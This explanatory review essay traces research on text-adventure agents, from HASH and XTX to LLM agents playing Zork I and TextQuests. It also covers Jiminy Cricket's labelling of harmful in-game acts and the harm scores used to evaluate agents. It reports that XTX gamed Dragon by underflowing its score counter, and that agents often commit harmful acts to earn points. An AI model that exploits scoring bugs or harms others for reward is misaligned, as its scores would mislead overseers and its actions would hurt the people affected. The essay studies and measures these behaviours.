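More recent tests with nonsense words use language models as the players. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) had models read accounts of past adventures, infer a hidden rule, such as which weapon defeats which guardian, and act on it. Replacing meaningful names with invented ones like "krev_A" made little difference. But the rules were arbitrary by design, so knowing what a ranger is would not reveal which weapon to buy. The rest of the text was also still in English.

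Meaning mattered more in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), a study in which models reasoned about games from their written rules. The models did best with the original terms. When those terms were replaced, random strings hurt performance least and ordinary dictionary words hurt it most, apparently because the words' usual meanings conflicted with the rules. Such a conflict would not affect HASH, which has no access to the meanings of words.

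### Adding codes to the text

Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*, asked whether codes and text encoders might work better together. They focused on information missing from the current observation. For example, an agent that needs a lantern benefits from knowing which room it last saw one in.

Their agent keeps the latest description of every room it has visited. It also records the names of the neighbouring rooms, which helps it tell apart places with the same name, such as the many rooms called "Maze". The agent finds the neighbours by trying each direction and then restoring the game, which a human player can't do without using up moves. It turns these records into random vectors, as HASH does, and gives them to DRRN alongside the normal encoded text.

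On six games, this raised the average from DRRN's 28% to 36%. The gain can't be credited to the codes alone, because the new agent also had INV-DY's training tasks and an attention mechanism that matches words in the observation to words in the command, and removing either lowered its score in *Zork I*. HASH alone already averaged 34% on these games, again largely because of *Pentari*.

Another problem with the comparison is that Gu and colleagues took DRRN's scores from the 2021 paper but trained their own agent on the latest version of Jericho. When Tuyls and colleagues reran plain DRRN, it averaged 35% on the same six games. Their rerun included extra commands in four of the games, so it isn't an exact match either, but it suggests that much of the gain could come from changes to the software.

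The second experiment is a cleaner comparison. When Gu and colleagues removed the text encoders and left only the codes for the game's state, the average fell from 36% to 21%. The score dropped from 51.2 to 4.1 in *Zork I* but barely changed in *Detective*. With Jericho's own identifier for the true state, the agent still averaged 37% with text encoders and 22% without them, so poor guesses about the state did not cause the drop.

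This seems to contradict the 2021 result, in which an agent that saw only codes did as well as DRRN. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to HASH's use of separate codes for the game's latest reply, the inventory and the room description. If the player returns to a room with a new item, the inventory code changes but the room code can stay the same, so the agent can reuse some of what it has learned. When one code covers the whole state, opening a window changes the code completely, and the agent has to start learning again.

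Gu and colleagues take this to confirm that meaning is important when a game has very many situations and commands. The experiment shows more directly that an agent needs a way to carry over what it learns from one situation to a similar one. Text encoders provide this, but HASH's three separate codes also provide some of it without any knowledge of words. A fairer test of meaning would have combined the state codes with HASH's three codes instead of removing the text, but Gu and colleagues do not report that combination.

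### The ethics statement

The blindfold paper ends with a short statement on ethics. Yao and colleagues write that autonomous agents could have a large effect on society, so their understanding of the world and their objectives should align with those of humans. People use language to convey ideas and make decisions, and the results suggest that agents trained by reinforcement learning may not understand it as humans do. Yao and colleagues call for further study.

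The experiment addresses only the first of these two concerns. It shows that a good score is weak evidence that an agent understands a text as a person would, because an agent with no access to the words can earn the same score. It does not test the agents' objectives, since all the variants trained for points in the game and only INV-DY received an extra reward for exploration.

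## What was built on the two papers, and how language models play text games now

### Jiminy Cricket: penalties for harmful commands

An agent that plays only for points may harm other characters. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens, with CALM as the base agent. They used 25 text games by Infocom, the publisher of *Zork I*. A team of students learned Infocom's programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code, labelling the places where a player can do something good or bad.

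Each label records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder counts as 3 and theft as 2. A failed attempt counts one less, with a minimum of 1. An act gets a bad label if anything about it is bad, even if the circumstances could justify it. The games often reward such acts. In the expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earn points have a bad label.

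Hendrycks and colleagues retrained CALM without these games and let the agent practise from five starting points in each, the last one 80% of the way through the walkthrough. If the agent had started only from the beginning, it would have got stuck early and met far fewer of the labelled situations.

To steer the agent, they added a classifier, a version of the language model RoBERTa trained on moral judgements of short everyday scenarios. It reads each candidate command as a sentence, such as "I eat egg.", and returns a score f(a) for how immoral the command is. The agent then chooses using adjusted Q-values:

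Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − 10 · 1[f(a) > τ]

The term 1[f(a) > τ] equals 1 if the score is above a fixed threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. Under DRRN's softmax, subtracting 10 makes a command about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others, so the penalty nearly rules it out.

In the table, immorality is the total seriousness of the harm to others in one round, and completion is the share of the remaining points the agent earned.

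| Agent | Immorality | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among CALM's candidates | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| CALM with the classifier's penalty | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| CALM with a penalty based on the true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

The classifier's penalty reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of points. The paper's text reports a 64% reduction and improvements in 23 of the 25 games, but its table supports only 39% and 22 games. Just over half of the reduction comes from *Starcross* and *Moonmist*. In the other 23 games, immorality fell by about a quarter.

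Random play was almost as harmful as play for points. At this level of play, most of the harm probably comes from the commands CALM proposes, not from the pursuit of reward. That could change further into the games. The walkthroughs contain few unnecessary bad acts and still reach 14.12, so a near-ban on harm would eventually block progress, though agents that complete less than 4% of a game rarely get that far.

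The result with the true labels shows that the penalty works well when the classifier is right. RoBERTa answered only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions correctly, and it classified each command without information about the situation. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 from the game's reward after a harmful act, which takes the consequences into account. This worked less well, and immorality was 1.26 even with the true labels.

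In this design, only the classifier has to use the meaning of a command. DRRN still learns only to predict points, and in principle HASH could play under the same penalty.

### XTX: returning to the best past play

The agents in both Princeton papers often found good sequences of moves that they could not repeat. Tuyls and colleagues, a group that included Yao and Narasimhan, built an agent named XTX, for "eXploit-Then-eXplore", to fix this. It uses the handicap and works as follows:

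1. The agent selects some of its past rounds, favouring high scores and, among rounds with equal scores, short ones.
2. It trains a network with GPT-2's architecture to predict the next command in those rounds from the current observation and the two previous commands.
3. In a new round it follows this network until it has matched the best score among the selected rounds, or has played as many moves as the longest of them.
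4. It then switches to INV-DY, whose bonus encourages exploration, for at least 50 more moves unless the game ends first.

The first phase is mostly imitation, but at each move there is a 1/(2T) chance that INV-DY chooses instead, where T is the maximum number of moves in the round. On average, INV-DY chooses at most one move every two rounds, but without those moves XTX got completely stuck in *Zork I*.

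| Agent | Mean normalised score, 12 games | *Zork I* |
|---|---|---|
| DRRN | 29.5% | 40.3 |
| INV-DY | 28.4% | 44.1 |
| XTX with random exploration | 49.2% | 34.1 |
| XTX | 56.3% | 103.4 |

The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 27% and its introduction as 5.8%. Both figures fit the results. XTX leads DRRN's average by 27 percentage points, while the 5.8% figure compares XTX with the best rival in each game, which is often the version of XTX with random exploration.

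Part of the larger figure comes from a bug in *Dragon*. XTX averaged 96.7 points out of a possible 25 because it found a way to make the game's score counter underflow. The average counts this as 100%. Without *Dragon*, XTX leads DRRN by 19 percentage points instead of 27.

The rest of the gain is real, but most of it comes from remembering a route and returning to where it ended. Random exploration from there is enough to bring the average to 49.2%. The main exception is *Zork I*, where random exploration did worse than plain DRRN and only INV-DY's exploration got the agent past the troll and the cellar. When Tuyls and colleagues let random events vary between rounds, the *Zork I* score fell to 67.7, still well above DRRN's 41.3. They did not test XTX with codes in place of the text, so we don't know how much its scores would drop.

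### From CALM and HASH to language agents

XTX made trial-and-error learning more effective. In his dissertation, Yao argued for a different kind of agent. He writes that CALM showed a language model can bring general knowledge to a game it has not seen, but choosing among the model's commands still depended on training in that one game. HASH showed that an agent trained this way can use words as markers and memorise which ones lead to points.

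Yao contrasts this with a person who enters the living room in *Zork I* for the first time and thinks that something might be under the rug. Such a thought affects what the player does next without changing anything in the game. Yao therefore defines language agents as agents that "process observations to actions via internal mechanisms of natural language reasoning". By this definition, CALM with DRRN is not a language agent even though it reads and produces text, because it turns text into Q-values without reasoning in words. A robot that reasons over captions of what its camera sees could be one.

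In his dissertation, Yao concludes from HASH that the reinforcement learning agent is not learning to understand the game through meaning. This is a stronger claim than the experiment supports, because the scores show only that the agent doesn't need to understand meaning to earn them. The poor results when DRRN's encoders were moved from *Zork I* to *Zork III* support his conclusion better, though they come from one pair of games.

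He also calls CALM "the first work that applies a language model to build an agent", which is too broad. Golovin, an agent that Kostka and colleagues described in 2017, used language models built from fantasy books and decompiled games. In 2018 Tao and colleagues trained a sequence-to-sequence network, which turns one text into another, to write the admissible commands in computer-generated cooking games. In 2019 Urbanek and colleagues used BERT, a pre-trained model from Google, to select what characters say and do in a fantasy world. The CALM paper itself counts its simple bigram model as a language model. CALM may have been the first to use a large pre-trained model to write commands for a reinforcement learning agent in games made for people.

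Yao also concludes from the two papers that researchers should move on from text games. An agent can master a small, closed world through rules or trial and error, without general reasoning, and is then hard to use elsewhere. Websites and software are just as easy to run at scale, but far more open-ended. In WebShop, a simulated shop that Yao and others built, the agent gets a request for a product and has to search, compare items, choose options and buy. SWE-bench, another project co-authored by Yao and Narasimhan, gives a model a real bug report and the program's code, then runs the program's tests on its fix.

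### ReAct: reasoning between moves

*ReAct* (2022), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues, put into practice the idea of treating thought as an action. The agent can choose from A ∪ L, where A is the set of actions in the environment and L is the set of all possible texts. If it picks an action, the environment returns an observation. If it writes a thought, the environment doesn't change, but the thought becomes part of the text that the model reads before its next step. The researchers put one or two worked examples, with thoughts and actions mixed, into the model's prompt instead of training it for the task.

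They tested this in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as finding a pepper shaker and putting it in a drawer. A thought might break the task into steps or note where a pepper shaker is likely to be. The language model PaLM completed 71% of the tasks with the best prompt that included thoughts, compared with 45% with the best prompt that included only actions. An agent trained on many expert demonstrations completed 37%.

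A ReAct agent also can't succeed the way HASH did, by learning through trial and error which codes lead to points, because it gets only two examples and no practice. It has to rely on what the model learned in training about pepper shakers and drawers, unless the training data included the game itself.

### TextQuests

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on the 25 Infocom games from Jiminy Cricket. The models followed the same pattern of brief reasoning and then one command. They had no list of admissible actions and no practice rounds, but they could read the full session history and return to any earlier point in the game, much as people save and restore. Each run lasted up to 500 steps.

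Phan and colleagues measured progress through a set of necessary checkpoints instead of using the games' points, which often reward side activities. Each model played once with Infocom's official hint booklets and once without. The harm score adds up the bad acts labelled for Jiminy Cricket.

| Model | Progress, no hints | Progress, with hints | Games finished with hints | Harm, no hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
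| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 5 | 17.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 4 | 19.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 3 | 30.4 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 3 | 18.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 3 | 15.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8% | 7.7% | 0 | 7.4 |

No model finished any game without hints. Still, CALM had earned under 4% of the points in these games after thousands of practice moves in each. The two measures differ, but not by enough to explain the gap in results.

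Many failures involved losing track of a long session. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then could not get down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had just typed. In *Zork I*, models misremembered the room where they had dropped a matchbook.

The harm scores are harder to interpret. Grok 4 and o3 made about the same progress, but Grok 4 did far more harm, so the score does reflect a difference in how models play. It also grows with playing time: when GPT-5 played for 800 steps instead of 500, its progress rose by about a tenth and its harm by half. The Center for AI Safety, where Phan and colleagues work, now includes the harm score in a safety ranking of models. AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* says the score measures how likely a model is to take "intentionally harmful actions". That overstates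 what the labels record, since they also include harm that a game requires.

### Zork I in 2026

Yao's remark that *Zork I* was unsolved still seems to hold, at least in published tests of play without a guide. Gerrits (2026), in *Playing With AI*, had versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini play it 40 times. The models averaged less than 10% of the 350 points, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, reached about 75. Neither detailed instructions from the game's manual nor extended thinking made a difference. ChatGPT kept going back to a mailbox it had already emptied. Gerrits concludes that the models lack metacognition, the ability to monitor their own thinking.

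The rules of the test make the scores look worse than they are. A run ended when the player died, whereas the models in TextQuests could go back and try again, which raised some models' progress by more than ten percentage points. A score of 75 is also slightly higher than the best score among the ten first-time human players in Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht's study. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a web browser by itself, did no better in an informal trial described in *Agentic AI gets lost* (2026). Its best score in ten attempts was 40, though it also had to deal with pop-up advertisements.

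Other researchers let a language model replay the same game and learn from its failures. In one such method, Reflexion, which Yao's dissertation also covers, the agent writes down what went wrong and reads its notes before the next attempt. Wizwand's *Text Adventure Game Playing on Jericho*, a web page that collects published scores, lists 59.8 points for Reflexion in *Zork I* and 73 for the leading method, APEX, from May 2026. A second Wizwand list, *Text-based game playing on Jericho Zork1 (test)*, gives Reflexion only 26.1, so results from different setups are not comparable. XTX scored 103 points in 2022, more than any of these, but it had Jericho's list of actions and far more practice.

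Models get much further with a guide. Affine Layer's *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?* reports a test in which every player received the manual, a map and instructions for winning. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 222 points in 348 moves. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro almost finished the game, but it had died once and lost ten points, which left it unable to reach the ending. (The results table lists its score as 15, which doesn't fit this account and is probably an error.) A person with the same material won in 360 moves. Each player had only one run, and following a guide is a different skill from solving the puzzles. But the models in Gerrits's study seemed to lack even the first skill, since instructions didn't help them.

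### Walkthroughs in the training data

Yao and colleagues could keep their test games out of CALM's training transcripts. Nobody can do this for *Zork I* with a current model, because solutions have been widely available online for decades, so a good score may come from memory. Aiken (2026), in *zork-bench*, gives the example of the Loud Room, which is solved by typing "echo". A model that types it as soon as it enters the room has probably recalled the answer.

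Yet the models recall the solutions only in fragments. In Gerrits's test, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that the maze in *Zork I* "has a specific solution", then explored it by trial and error. In one run it dropped its lantern to mark the way and later had no light in a dark area. In TextQuests, GPT-5's progress nearly doubled when it received the hint booklets, which suggests it did not know them by heart.

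Aiken's test software can change the facts of *Zork I* to separate memory from reasoning. For example, the jewelled egg in the tree becomes a pot of gold under a mushroom. A model playing the altered game can still use the meaning of the words but can't rely on a memorised solution. This is almost the reverse of the blindfold experiment, in which HASH could memorise the game without access to the meaning of the words. Aiken left the results for a later post. A full equivalent of HASH for a current model, with every text in a Jericho game replaced by a code, does not seem to exist. The closest tests are those by Zheng and colleagues and in the study of general game playing, which use invented names and scrambled rules.

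Using a new game is a simpler way to avoid the problem of memory. James, in *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* (2026), describes a ten-room dungeon written from scratch. The player needs three keys and must work out how a crank turns one of the rooms. Claude Opus 5 was the first model to escape. According to the companion post *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, it played inside a program that made it state hypotheses before each move, revise them afterwards and keep a map of causes and effects. James had adjusted that program the night before and had some reservations about how the model reached the solution, so this single run is promising but not yet a reliable result.

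Stronger evidence that recent models can learn an unfamiliar world comes from outside text games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with a standard setup and 99.9% with a setup that preserved its earlier reasoning. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, and it used its own shorthand to write down the rules it discovered. The low *Zork I* scores from early 2026 are therefore a poor guide to what the newest models could do in the game.
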